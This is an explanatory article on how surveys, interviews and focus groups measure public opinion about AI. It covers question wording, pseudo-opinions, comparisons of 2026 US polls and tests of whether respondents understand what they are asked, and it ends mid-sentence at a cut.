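# Interviews, focus groups and surveys for measuring public opinion on AI: comprehension, representativeness and scale

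## Three ways to ask the public about AI

Researchers study public opinion about artificial intelligence (AI) by asking people who do not build AI systems what they know about them, what they hope or fear from them, and what they want companies and governments to do. Most of this research relies on surveys, interviews or focus groups, and both governments and AI companies pay for it. The British government has repeated the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's survey, *Public attitudes to data and AI*, since 2021, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published the fourth round in 2024. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide on how its models should behave (*Collective alignment*, 2025). It then changed its Model Spec, the document that sets out that behaviour, in response to disagreements the survey revealed.

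### What the researcher does

In a survey, the researcher asks many people the same questions, usually with set answer options. Writing the questions takes most of the skill, because nobody will be there to fix a bad one. Adams and Cox (2008), in *Questionnaires, in-depth interviews and focus groups*, a textbook chapter for people who study how humans use computers, list the usual faults: two questions in one, double negatives, words that mean different things to different readers, and a question order that nudges people towards a more or less favourable answer. Once the questionnaire is ready, the researcher can send it to a great many people with little extra effort.

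A survey produces a percentage and, if the researcher repeats the question, a trend. In June 2026 the American polling organisation Pew Research Center (2026) asked Americans how they felt about the growing role of AI in everyday life. It found that 52% were more concerned than excited, up from 37% in 2021. Only 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally. These figures don't show why people answered as they did. One person in the 52% may be worried about losing a job and another about a child's homework.

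An interview is a one-to-one conversation, guided by topics, in which the interviewer can explain and ask follow-up questions. Adams and Cox advise starting with the person's background and then letting them "let off steam", because people tend to arrive with a few points they are determined to make and will keep returning to them until they have. The interviewer then raises any topics that have not come up. The interviewer should talk for no more than 5 to 15% of the time and should probe without prompting, for example by asking "What do you mean by that?" rather than "Do you mean this?", which suggests an answer. Researchers then transcribe the recording and code it, which means sorting what people said into themes. Interviews show how people reason, including about matters the researcher had not thought to ask about.

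Adams and Cox illustrate how much that can change with a study of computer passwords. The researchers began with a questionnaire about how well people remembered their passwords and got 139 replies. Half of the respondents wrote their passwords down, and those who often forgot a password were more likely to want less security. The questionnaire could not explain either finding, but some people answered its final, open question with more than a page, much of it about things the researchers had left out. So the researchers interviewed 30 people. The questionnaire had recorded real behaviour, but it focused on memory, which the interviews showed was not the main problem. People followed or dodged the rules depending on how sensitive they thought the information was and whether the rules fitted their work.

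A focus group is a moderated discussion among a few participants, usually three to ten, whose interaction is part of the data. Adams and Cox recommend no more than eight, because larger groups break up into separate conversations. The moderator introduces topics, keeps any one person from taking over, and repeats the group's view back to it. Participants are questioned less closely than in an interview, but they also question one another. In a study of digital libraries in hospitals and a university, one person's story about the technology often prompted someone else to recall a memory or flatly contradict it. People who resemble each other talk more easily, but they may also be keener to impress each other, so Adams and Cox recommend running several groups and comparing them.

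Some designs add expert evidence and time for discussion. In a citizens' jury, a small group chosen to mirror the population hears expert witnesses over several days, discusses the evidence and votes. The jury produces recommendations and explains its reasons, usually for a public body. In a deliberative poll, researchers survey a random sample, have its members read balanced material and discuss it in small groups, and then survey them again. The difference between the two surveys measures how far opinions move when people learn about a subject and discuss it.

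### Comprehension, representativeness and scale

Comprehension is whether people understand what they are judging. If someone describes a robot when the question was about software, an interviewer can clear up the misunderstanding. In a survey, that person just ticks a box, and their answer is counted in the results even though they misunderstood the question.

A sample is representative if it mirrors the population. The strictest method is a probability sample, in which every member of the population has a known, non-zero chance of selection. Researchers who cannot afford one often set quotas for age, sex or education, or give more weight to answers from underrepresented groups. Any list they recruit from will leave somebody out. Adams and Cox give the example of the telephone book, which misses people who have no phone or whose number is unlisted. This problem is worse for an online survey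 about AI, because the people it misses have the least experience of the subject. The British government's tracker therefore added 200 interviews with digitally excluded adults to its main sample of 4,000.

Scale is how many people, subgroups and countries a researcher can cover, and at what cost. Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the AI model Claude, reported on an online survey of 51,993 Americans that the polling firm YouGov carried out. A much smaller survey would have been enough for a national percentage. The larger sample allowed separate results for each state, though the margin of error rose from 0.6 percentage points for the country to 9.1 points in the least populous states. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) reports answers from 32 countries.

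A large sample can still be unrepresentative. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* draws on interviews that an AI system conducted with 80,508 people, many more than took the company's survey, but all of them were Claude users. Anthropic had to run the survey to hear from people who do not use AI.

Anthropic describes the choice of method as a trade-off between "depth and volume", and OpenAI's *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* describes it as one between "nuance and scale". The trade-off arises mostly because interviews take so much labour. Each one requires a human interviewer's full attention, then more hours for transcription and coding, so a project may stop at a few dozen. In a sample of 30, each person accounts for more than three percentage points, so the sample is too small for a national estimate, however well the interviewees understood the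 questions.

### Why AI makes the choice harder

Researchers surveying the public about AI cannot assume that most people have experience with the subject and understand it, as they could in a survey about bus fares. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, found that 66% of people across the countries they surveyed regularly and intentionally use AI, while about half feel they do not understand it, or when and how it is used. People also encounter AI without choosing to. For example, someone whose loan application goes through an automated system will usually see only the decision.

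The word "AI" is itself a difficulty for survey designers. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI, point out that AI "is not just one thing": researchers have asked about chatbots, self-driving cars, facial recognition, algorithms, robots and AI in general, and experts do not always agree on what counts. In the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), the source of the figures from Gillespie and colleagues, respondents read a definition before the main questions. This gives them a more similar understanding of the term, but the results then describe people who have just read a definition. NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* describes a British survey that instead asked about specific uses, because views differ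 so much between them.

Even a specific use of AI can involve a choice that few people have considered. Suppose a hospital can buy one of two systems that help to diagnose a disease. One is more accurate but cannot give reasons for its conclusions. The other makes more mistakes but can explain each conclusion to the patient. The choice depends partly on how much people value explainability, the degree to which an AI system's decision can be explained to the person it affects. Before answering, a person might want to know how many more mistakes the second system makes, whether they are missed illnesses or false alarms, what the explanation would look like, whether a doctor checks the result, and why the hospital cannot have both. Survey writers have only a few sentences to explain all this. An interviewer can answer questions as they arise, but each reply could bias the person's answer. In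 a focus group, another participant may reply first and may be wrong. Researchers have put the choice between accuracy and explanation to the British public in both a survey and citizens' juries, so the results of the two methods can be compared.

The speed of change in AI also makes opinion hard to track over time. *How do people feel about AI* (2025), from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute that works on data and AI, covers eight uses of the technology. Six come from the survey's previous round in 2022/23 and two are new, so only the six can show a trend. Keeping the wording fixed doesn't fully solve the problem. Pew's baseline for its question about AI in daily life dates from 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, and Pew Research Center (2026) also found Americans using chatbots more than ever before. Some of the 15-point rise in concern may come from people who changed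 their minds, and some from people who were, in effect, answering about a different technology. Dreksler and colleagues recommend a fixed core of repeated questions with room for new ones, which seems about the best a survey can do. Interviewers can ask what someone means by "AI", but a few dozen new interviews each year would measure trends poorly.

### Who asks, and by which method

Surveys are the most common method in research on public attitudes to AI. In *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 publications on the subject published between 2011 and 2025, and nearly 60% relied on surveys. Survey experiments, in which researchers show different versions of a question to randomly chosen groups, made up 12.4%, interviews 8.4%, and a general category of qualitative methods 6.0%. The full list adds up to more than 100%, so some publications must fall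 into more than one category. The United States was the subject of 28.3% of the publications, compared with 9.6% for Germany and 9.2% for the United Kingdom.

The true share of interviews and focus groups is probably somewhat higher. Biały and colleagues searched for phrases such as "public opinions" and "public attitudes", and a paper based on interviews with patients about a diagnostic tool may contain neither. Dreksler and colleagues found interview and focus-group studies on particular settings such as healthcare, care homes and education but few on AI in general, though they had not searched for such studies systematically.

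The Ada Lovelace Institute's *What do the public think about AI?* (2023), a smaller, rapid review of mostly British evidence, has a different balance. It draws on 14 representative surveys, nine deliberative processes such as citizens' juries, six studies with interviews or focus groups, and one project in which members of the affected group helped to do the research. Surveys are still the largest group, at just under half of the total. Deliberation features heavily partly because the institute, which has run several citizens' juries, included its own work.

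Academics, polling firms, consultancies, think tanks, governments and companies all ask the public about AI, and some keep their results private, according to Dreksler and colleagues. Their review also reports on AI SHARE, a database of survey questions about AI from 2014 to 2023. Academic publications supplied 92% of its 189 surveys of the public. The database holds only surveys, so it cannot show how common surveys are compared with other methods, but it does show how researchers run them. Online studies made up 91% of 175. Among 112 studies, only 18% used probability samples, and 43% recruited people online without quotas or adjustments. Researchers choose surveys for their representativeness, but in practice the surveys often lack it. Only 11% of the questions offered a "don't know" option, so most gave people no way to say that they had no opinion.

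Some researchers combine methods. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025), which calls surveys the most common direct way to gather views on AI, cites a study in India that added in-depth interviews to a survey and another that paired an online survey with focus groups of people who make entertainment media. Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Surveys Considered Harmful?*, went through 44 papers with public surveys on AI and questioned how well such surveys serve as a form of public participation. Most projects still have to put the bulk of their money into one method, and the usual expectations behind that decision, which the evidence will test, are these:

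| Method | Comprehension | Representativeness | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | Low: nobody can explain a question or notice a misunderstanding | High, if the sample is sound | High: thousands of people, many countries |
| Interview | High: the interviewer can explain and ask back | Low: often a few dozen people | Low: hours of work for each person |
| Focus group | Fairly high: people can ask and correct each other, but each says less | Low: a few small groups | Low, though one session covers several people |

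## How people answer survey questions about AI

To answer a survey question, a person has to understand it, recall relevant information, form a judgement, and fit that judgement to one of the options. The psychologists Roger Tourangeau, Lance Rips and Kenneth Rasinski set out this four-step model in *The Psychology of Survey Response* (2000). The process may take a few seconds and can go wrong at any step.

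### Four steps through one question

Pew Research Center asks Americans whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited. Fifty-two percent said they were more concerned than excited.

To understand a question about AI, a respondent has to decide what counts as AI. In *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, Lau and Nugroho describe interviews with 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom, held in late 2025 as the polling company prepared a survey of more than 140 countries. Most took AI to mean chatbots, and often left out search tools, smart home devices and the predictive systems that businesses use. Some South Africans called all of it "ChatGPT". If Americans think the same way, many of Pew's respondents are judging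 chatbots rather than, for example, the software that sorts job applications. Gallup also tested an abstract definition, that AI lets computers do things that usually require human thinking, but it confused people more than it helped. The final version lists common uses and names particular tools.

Answers to survey questions about AI vary with what people have in mind. In October 2025, the newsletter Second Raven asked 500 American adults whether products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks. An AI interviewer then asked what they had been picturing. *What Do People Really Think About AI?* reports that 50% agreed and 20% disagreed overall. Among people who had thought only about effects on individuals, such as saving time at work, 62% agreed and 10% disagreed. Among the 36% who had also thought about society, 31% agreed and 39% disagreed. This doesn't prove that thinking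 about society makes people more negative. Respondents weren't assigned what to think about, and people who already dislike AI may be quicker to think of job losses. They also explained their answers afterward, when they may have been looking for reasons to justify them.

Then the respondent has to weigh these thoughts against each other. One of Gallup's interviewees in India was "70% hopeful and 30% worried". A South African was proud of using ChatGPT as his company's fifteenth employee, uneasy about jobs in his country, and afraid that AI might one day kill people. Pew's question doesn't specify how to combine these feelings, or whether to count a distant danger as heavily as a useful tool.

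The last step in answering a question is to pick an option. Pew Research Center swaps the order of "excited" and "concerned" between respondents so that the order doesn't favor either one. But its online questionnaire has no "don't know" option, and its telephone interviewers don't read one out. A person with no feelings about AI can leave the question blank, which only 1% did, or choose "equally concerned and excited". The 37% who chose this may therefore include people with strong feelings both ways and people with hardly any.

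Gallup's interviewees objected to a similar choice between "more hopeful" and "more worried", so Gallup replaced it with separate yes-or-no questions about each emotion. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national telephone survey from March, also asked about concern and excitement separately. It found that 80% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned about AI and 35% were very or somewhat excited. Those figures add up to 115%, so at least 15% were both concerned and excited.

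### Opinions that did not exist before the question

In 1964 the American political scientist Philip Converse argued that large parts of the public have no opinion to recall on many political questions. His paper *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* used a study that asked the same Americans the same policy questions several times over four years. On a typical question, about 65% of people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 50% expected if everyone had answered by tossing a coin. Converse estimated that 90% of members of Congress would have kept their position.

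Answers given two years apart matched only as well as answers given four years apart. If people had been changing their minds, the answers closer together should have matched better. Converse proposed that one group held a fixed opinion and everyone else answered at random. On that model, 13 in 20 people would land on the same side twice if 30% had a fixed opinion and 70% were guessing, since half of the guessers would do so by luck.

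The model almost perfectly fitted the answers to one question, which asked whether government or private business should provide things like housing and electric power. Fewer than 20% of the electorate seemed to have a real opinion on it. The model fitted the other questions less well, which Converse attributed to a small number of people who had really changed their minds. Answers were less stable on subjects further from everyday life, such as foreign aid, than on closer ones, such as jobs.

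To check whether answers were unstable just because the questions were badly written, Converse looked at people who had raised a subject themselves elsewhere in the interview. Their answers to the same questions were much more stable, so the wording worked well enough for people who cared about the subject.

In 1980, George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked people about a law that did not exist. Capital Research Center's *Deception & Misdirection* gives the wording as "Some people say that the 1975 Public Affairs Act should be repealed", followed by a question about whether the respondent agreed. A third of people gave an opinion. When the researchers screened out people who did not know about the subject, about 10% still gave one. Bishop called these answers "pseudo-opinions", according to the University of Cincinnati's *Vanity Fair* (2019). A pseudo-opinion is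 an answer about something the respondent had no view on before being asked. Questions about real but obscure bills produced similar results. For example, 31% of Americans gave an opinion on the Agricultural Trade Act of 1978. Still, about two-thirds of people in these studies declined to answer, even when they weren't explicitly invited to.

Some pseudo-opinions involve more thought than a random answer. Sturgis and Smith (2010), in *Fictitious issues revisited*, asked people in Britain about made-up issues, including a Monetary Control Bill. People who said they were interested in politics were more likely to offer an opinion, while people who knew more about politics were less likely to. The effect of interest was stronger when the interviewer had asked about it first, presumably because someone who has just claimed to follow politics doesn't want to look ignorant. Sturgis and Smith concluded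 that respondents guess what the bill is about, then answer based on that guess, their party loyalties and the politics of the day. The same could easily happen with AI. Someone who has never heard of "pre-deployment evaluations" may take them to mean safety checks and say they support them. The researcher then learns something about the person's view of safety checks in general, but very little about who they think should evaluate a model, when, or what should happen if it fails.

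John Zaller's book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) offers an explanation for both firm and shaky answers. Zaller called it "essentially a synthesis and extension" of Converse's early work, according to Washington Monthly's *Remembering Philip Converse* (2015). In Zaller's account, most people have a mixture of considerations rather than a finished opinion, and a survey answer is roughly an average of the few that come to mind at that moment. Suppose someone has six worries and four hopes about AI, all equally easy to recall, and three of the ten come to mind when a pollster calls. Worries will outnumber hopes two times out of three. The same person could give Pew opposite answers in June and July without changing their mind or guessing. A news story about layoffs, or an earlier question about hacking, makes a worried answer more likely by making some of the worries easier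 to recall.

The psychologist Jon Krosnick studied how much effort people put into answering survey questions. Many respondents satisfice, which means they give an acceptable answer with little thought. They may choose the middle option, agree with whatever statement they see, or tick "don't know". Krosnick argued that this is more likely when a question is hard, when the respondent finds such thinking difficult, and when they have little reason to try. A hard question about AI near the end of a long online survey can easily meet all three conditions. Offering a "don't know" option can reduce pseudo-opinions by letting people with no opinion say so, but people who do have an opinion may satisfice by choosing it rather than working out their answer.

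### Five surveys of the same country

If answers depended mainly on wording and chance, surveys that asked Americans about AI in different ways should disagree about whether the public likes it. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys from 2026, all with probability samples, which makes the effects of wording easier to see. The five are the Pew and Quinnipiac surveys, Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), a University of Pennsylvania survey published in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and a poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, reported in ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026).

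| Survey, 2026 | What people judged | Negative | Positive | Middle option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June | Feelings about AI in daily life | 52% | 9% | 37% |
| Gallup, May | More harm or more good | 39% | 9% | 52% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June to July | Impact on the US over ten years | 39% | 18% | 35% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, March | More harm or more good in day-to-day life | 55% | 34% | None |
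| ABC News, October | Good or bad for society | 57% | 42% | None |

Offering a middle option makes the most visible difference. No more than 18% of people were positive in the three surveys that offered one, compared with 34% and 42% in the other two. Gallup and Quinnipiac both asked about harm and good, but only Gallup let people answer that AI does equal amounts of each, and 52% chose that answer. The ratio of negative to positive answers ranges from nearly six to one in Pew's survey to about 1.4 to one in the ABC poll. Roser highlights Pew's ratio of more than five to one, but that figure depends heavily on Pew's format. The surveys also differ in subject and date, so comparing them can't show exactly how much the middle option matters.

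Whether a question asks about AI's effect on people personally or on society matters at least as much. When the ABC poll also asked people whether AI was good or bad for them personally, 50% said good and 49% said bad. The share who said good was eight points higher than when the same people judged AI's effect on society. That supports Second Raven's idea that the two lines of thought lead to different answers, though the gap is much smaller than the 31 points between Second Raven's two groups.

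Answers differ more when questions ask about more specific subjects. In Quinnipiac's March survey, 45% of Americans said AI would do more harm than good in health care, and 43% said it would do more good than harm. For education, 64% expected more harm and 27% more good. Annenberg found that 57% expected AI to have a positive impact on medical research and 16% a negative one, while for personal privacy the figures were 6% and 69%. A general question about AI covers all these subjects, and each respondent decides how much weight to give each one.

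Defining AI for respondents doesn't seem to have changed Pew's results much. In November 2021, Pew asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs", which it said were "designed to learn tasks that humans typically do", such as recognising speech and pictures. From December 2022 it dropped the definition and asked about "artificial intelligence (AI)". The share of people who were more concerned than excited went from 37% to 38%, and the share who were more excited went from 18% to 15%. The more concerned share then rose to 52% by August 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. The new wording can't explain that rise, because it was already in use in December 2022. It may still have had some effect in 2022, because ChatGPT came out two weeks before that survey and a change in opinion could have offset the effect of the wording. Only an experiment that gave each wording to a random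 half of the sample at the same time could isolate the effect of the wording.

All five surveys found more negative than positive views of AI overall, with and without a middle option, with and without a definition, by telephone and online, and whether they asked about feelings or consequences. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a similar result from another probability sample that was asked a different question. In that survey, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too quickly and 8% said too slowly. Together, these results are strong evidence that Americans as a whole are wary of AI. Roser's title slightly overstates the finding, though, because people were not more negative than positive when ABC asked about themselves, or when Annenberg asked about medical research. A 2025 Ipsos poll on the benefits and drawbacks of AI products and services found Americans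 split 42% to 41%, according to Second Raven.

The surveys are less consistent on whether opinion is getting worse. In the year to spring 2026, the share of Americans who expected more harm than good rose from 44% to 55% in Quinnipiac's surveys and from 31% to 39% in Gallup's. Pew's measure of concern rose only from 50% to 52%. Gallup's figure had been 40% in 2023, so the latest rise only returned it to about that level. Some of Quinnipiac's increase may come from people forming a view for the first time, since the share who gave no opinion fell from 18% to 11%. The results had hardly changed when the Quinnipiac University Poll repeated the question for its September edition, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

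### Broad attitudes and specific policies

National percentages can stay the same even if individuals answer at random, because the random changes cancel out. Asking the same people again, as Converse did, is a better test of whether their answers are consistent. Annenberg did this with 1,241 Americans, about four months apart. The correlation between a person's two answers on the impact of AI on the country was 0.64, where 1 would mean that the first answer predicted the second perfectly and 0 that it did not help at all. The correlation for how often people had used AI in the past month was 0.66, so their general opinion of AI was about as consistent as their reports of their own behaviour.

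That figure probably overstates somewhat how consistent people's answers are. It covers only 1,089 of the 1,241 people, apparently because Annenberg left out those who were unsure in either survey. It's also much easier to give the same answer after four months than after Converse's two years. Even so, the figure is evidence against the idea that most people make up their general view of AI on the spot. So are Gallup's interviews, in which many people who had heard of AI but never used it gave reasoned answers. One in India explained that AI tools improve as they receive more training data.

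Answers about data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI and other online services, were less stable, with a correlation of 0.55. Opposition to new ones nearby rose from 49% to 61% between Annenberg's two surveys. It rose by 12.5 percentage points among people who took part in both, so a change in the sample can't explain the rise. Guessing can't either, because it would have moved about as many people towards support as away from it. Americans were reacting to something, perhaps news coverage or a local dispute. An official who relied on the first survey would have misjudged opinion four months later.

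Wording also affected answers about data centres. Around the time of Annenberg's first survey, Quinnipiac found 65% opposed to an AI data centre in their community, compared with Annenberg's 49%. Annenberg's question did not mention AI, and it let people say they neither supported nor opposed a data centre, which 30% did. Support was nearly the same, at 24% for Quinnipiac and 21% for Annenberg, so many of the people who chose the neutral option might well have told Quinnipiac they were opposed.

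"Not sure" answers give some idea of which questions people lack opinions on. Pew's June survey offered that option on whether AI would lead to more or fewer jobs over 20 years, and 14% chose it, while only 1% skipped the question about feelings. YouGov (2026) found that 13% were unsure how far they trusted AI to make ethical decisions, and 8% were unsure whether they trusted it to provide accurate information. The shares were much higher for the questions on policy and geopolitics in Annenberg's first survey. A third of people were not sure whether the federal government or the states should take the lead on regulating AI, and 30% were unsure how AI would affect competition with China. People who had not used AI in the past month were the least certain, with 42% unsure who should regulate it, compared with 28% of heavy users. This suggests that many "not sure" answers reflect a lack of familiarity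 and not just satisficing.

In that survey, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Many Americans want more regulation but haven't decided who should do it. The same caution applies to the 86% who told Quinnipiac in September that AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards, even if that slows development. That majority is good evidence that people want outside checks on AI companies and would accept some delay to get them. It is much weaker evidence of support for any particular set of standards, because respondents did not have to know what the standards would require or who would write them. Asking about a fictitious AI law, in the style of the Public Affairs Act, would test more directly how many people will judge a policy they know nothing about.

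When people have thought little about a policy, their answers depend more on the ideas the question supplies, so anyone with a cause has a reason to choose those ideas carefully. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, attacks a Blue Rose Research poll about AI and the cost of living, arguing that it set out to find which rhetoric about AI "increases support for Democrats". Campaigns may have good reasons to test messages, but these tests show how people respond to arguments someone has picked for them, which may be quite different from what they would have said unprompted.

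Survey answers are probably weakest on technical choices, because few people have thought about them beforehand and the options themselves need explaining. In March, Quinnipiac asked Americans to suppose that an AI tool had been proven more accurate than a human at reading medical scans, and to say whether they would rely on the AI alone, a human alone, or both. Only 3% chose the AI, 14% chose the human, and 81% chose both. The 81% may have thought it through and wanted a second opinion, or they may have picked the easiest way to avoid a difficult choice. They may also have had quite different arrangements in mind, since the question didn't specify what should happen when the doctor and the AI disagree, or whether adding the doctor would make the result less accurate.

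## Testing whether respondents understand the options

Quinnipiac recorded only one answer from each person to its question about medical scans, so we can't tell how many of the 81% who wanted both the AI and the doctor understood the choice. Finding out requires a comprehension check, a question that tests whether respondents understand what they are judging. Several kinds of question look like comprehension checks but measure something else.

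### Attention, confidence, recall and application

Suppose a researcher asks people whether a company should follow a particular rule when it hires: the share of male applicants who get a job offer must equal the share of female applicants who do. Computer scientists call this rule demographic parity, and it is one of many ways to define fairness in hiring software. The researcher could check on respondents with any of these questions:

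| What the question measures | Example | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | What was the company choosing people for? | Whether they understood the rule |
| Self-rated understanding | How confident are you that you could apply the rule? | Misunderstandings they haven't noticed |
| Recall of facts just read | Does the rule compare men with women, or older applicants with younger ones? | Whether they can see what the rule would lead to |
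| Application to a new case | If 100 men and 200 women apply and 10 men get offers, how many women must get one? | Understanding in people who stumble over the arithmetic |

The answer to the last question is 20. Someone could get the other three "right" without knowing how to work it out.

Almost everyone passed the attention check in *You do understand that people don't trust technology?* (McCall, Carreira and colleagues, 2026). The study paid 966 Americans to take an online survey that described a privacy technique called a trusted execution environment. The technique sets aside a protected part of a computer where a program can work on private data that the computer's other software can't read or change. Only about 7% of respondents had come across it. The attention check asked either what the medical study in the description was for or what device the respondent was shopping for. Eight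 people got it wrong, and four of those got it right after rereading.

True/false statements about the technique were harder. In the first of two surveys, people judged 86.5% of the statements about its features correctly, but only 71.5% of those about its limits. McCall and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. People could find the features in the explanation but had to work out the limits themselves, so they may have been better at recalling information than applying it. They may also be slower to notice what a technology can't do. The survey questions can't separate these reasons, because the statements about limits were also the ones people had to work out.

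Self-ratings have a different weakness, in that people often don't know they have misunderstood. In *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows*, Ma, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) gave 293 parents the privacy policy of a children's learning app and then asked six questions about it, without letting them look back. At the end, 85.4% agreed that they understood the privacy terms, but only 24% (70 parents) had got at least five questions right on their first attempt. Some of the others had to try again, which brought the total to 99.

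Self-ratings seem to reflect familiarity more than understanding. Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, showed 35 people who work in human resources and 35 job seekers a dashboard that measures how fairly a job-matching system treats different groups. Self-rated understanding correlated only 0.26 with tested understanding, but 0.51 with how familiar people said they already were with fairness measures. People who found the tasks mentally demanding also rated their understanding lower, although their test scores weren't reliably worse. McKasy, Cacciatore and colleagues (2020), in *Operationalizing science literacy*, describe the same weak link between self-rated and factual knowledge in earlier research on topics such as genetically modified organisms and nanotechnology.

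### Finding misunderstandings before the survey

Some misunderstandings come from the question itself, and researchers can find many of these before the survey begins. In a cognitive interview, a person answers draft questions while thinking aloud, or explains afterwards what they took each one to mean and how they chose an answer. Gallup's cognitive interviews, which led it to drop an abstract definition of AI, also led it to change a much simpler question about how often people use AI. The most frequent option in the draft was "daily". Gallup split this category because, Lau and Nugroho report, it combined people who used AI once a day with people who used it many times a day, and the two groups differed strongly in how they used AI and how they felt about it.

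Respondents can misunderstand ordinary words as easily as technical ones. In *Privacy Cards for Surfacing Mental Models and Exploring Privacy Concerns* (2026), researchers used cards to talk with older adults about who might see the data from a voice-controlled device. One card read "An Amazon employee", by which the researchers meant a computer scientist who manages data, but the participants pictured people who deliver Amazon parcels or work in its warehouses. A survey question with the same phrase would have collected opinions about the wrong kind of employee. A comprehension check probably wouldn't have caught the misunderstanding, because its writer would have had to know that the phrase was ambiguous.

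Cognitive interviews can reveal a misunderstanding, but researchers usually do too few to estimate how common it is, and they can miss it altogether. If one person in ten misreads a phrase, there is a 39% chance that none of nine randomly chosen interviewees will misread it. With Gallup's 48 interviewees the chance would be below 1%, although people in one country may misread a phrase that is clear in another.

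Focus groups can test whether people understand a set of related terms. The British government uses "AI assurance" to mean measuring, evaluating and communicating whether AI systems are trustworthy and comply with regulations. It wanted to know whether the public would understand this term and related ones. Thinks Insight & Strategy's *Public Attitudes Towards AI Assurance* (2024) reports on focus groups with 35 people, chosen for a mix of backgrounds and of confidence with technology. Each person attended two 90-minute online groups, a week apart. The first covered what they knew about AI, why they trusted other products and services, and what they made of "AI assurance". The second covered particular kinds of assurance for four uses of AI with different levels of risk.

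The participants had not heard of AI assurance, but they quickly grasped the basic idea by comparing it with car safety tests, the school inspector Ofsted and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates banks and lenders. They assumed that somebody would inspect AI systems in a similar way, but couldn't say what the inspectors should look at.

Participants understood safety because they could picture a product test, but they found fairness much harder to understand. Most didn't know that bias was a risk, and they struggled to see how technology could treat job applicants unfairly. The exceptions were some people from ethnic minorities and some who were more confident about how AI works.

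As with "pre-deployment evaluations", many respondents might say that companies should test AI systems for fairness without understanding what there is to test. They might even pass a recall question, since they could repeat that the test was about fairness. The survey would first have to explain how software can treat one group worse than another, preferably with an example.

The moderators could return to the subject in more detail in the second session a week later, but by then the participants had already spent 90 minutes discussing AI and trust. Their first reactions therefore better indicate how someone would read the term in a survey. The second session is more useful for learning what people can understand with help. Thinks Insight & Strategy also found that participants had little interest in the details of testing and preferred a certificate from an independent, expert body.

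### A test of fairness rules

*Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics* (Saha, Schumann and colleagues, 2020) was an early attempt to measure understanding within a survey. The researchers first held cognitive interviews of about an hour each with nine people aged 20 to 66 from the Washington area. Some ignored the fairness rule they had just read and answered according to their own idea of fairness, so they could have understood the rule and still got the questions wrong. The researchers rewrote parts of the survey and added one question about whether people had applied the rule and another about what they thought of it.

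In August 2019 they gave the survey to 147 Americans. Each person read about a teacher handing out lollipops for art projects, a manager giving awards or a manager hiring staff. The decision-maker had to follow demographic parity. Nine questions tested whether people understood the rule, which stayed on the screen so that they didn't have to memorise it:

- Two questions had four possible answers. One was the question about 100 male and 200 female applicants. The other asked when a manager could make more offers to women than to men (when more women apply).
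- Four were true/false statements about what the rule implies. One was that the manager can always make offers only to the most qualified applicants, which is false. Another was that some men must get offers even if all the male applicants are unqualified, which is true.
- Three were worked cases. People saw a picture of six candidates, four from one group and two from the other, and said whether a particular set of decisions obeyed the rule.

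The survey then hid the rule and asked people to explain it in their own words. It also asked how confident they were that they could apply the rule, whether they had used it or their own ideas, and what they thought of it.

The average score was 6.2 out of 9. That sounds respectable, but people who guess get some answers right. If a share p of people know the answer to a question with k options and everyone else picks at random, the share who answer correctly is c = p + (1 − p)/k. Solving for p gives the standard correction for guessing:

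p = (c − 1/k)/(1 − 1/k)

If 70% of people get a true/false item right, correcting for guessing gives (0.7 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.4, so about 40% know the answer. The other 60% guess, and half of them guess correctly. With four options, the same 70% would imply that 60% know the answer. Converse's model of political opinions uses the same arithmetic.

Someone who guessed on all nine of Saha and colleagues' questions would get four right on average: half of the seven with two options and a quarter of the two with four. The average person scored 2.2 points above that, or 44% of the 5 remaining points. The same correction lowers McCall and colleagues' results from 86.5% to 73% for features and from 71.5% to 43% for limits.

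The formula assumes that people either know the answer or choose at random, which is often untrue. Someone who can rule out two of four options is more likely to answer correctly than the formula assumes, while someone with a firm misconception is less likely to. McKasy and colleagues gave 1,530 Americans seven true/false statements about science. In the group offered a scale from "definitely true" to "definitely false" and a "don't know" option, 52.3% wrongly thought that antibiotics kill viruses as well as bacteria. At most 47.7% can have answered correctly, so the formula would give a negative estimate of the share who knew the answer.

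A "don't know" option reduces guessing, but not equally for everyone. McKasy and colleagues cite research on political knowledge in which men scored higher than women partly because men were more willing to guess. Their own experiment suggests that offering "likely true" and "likely false" as answers encourages guessing. With those options, 26.2% of people were wrong about whether all radioactivity is man-made, compared with 19.2% of those who could choose only "true", "false" or "don't know". The average total score was almost the same in both groups.

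The correction for guessing estimates how many people know something, but not which people. A researcher who needs to classify individuals has to ask more questions. Half of guessers will pass a single true/false item, 19% will get at least four out of five right, and 3% will get all five. A stricter pass mark also fails more people who understand the subject but make a mistake.

Saha and colleagues also checked whether their nine questions measured the same thing. They used Cronbach's alpha:

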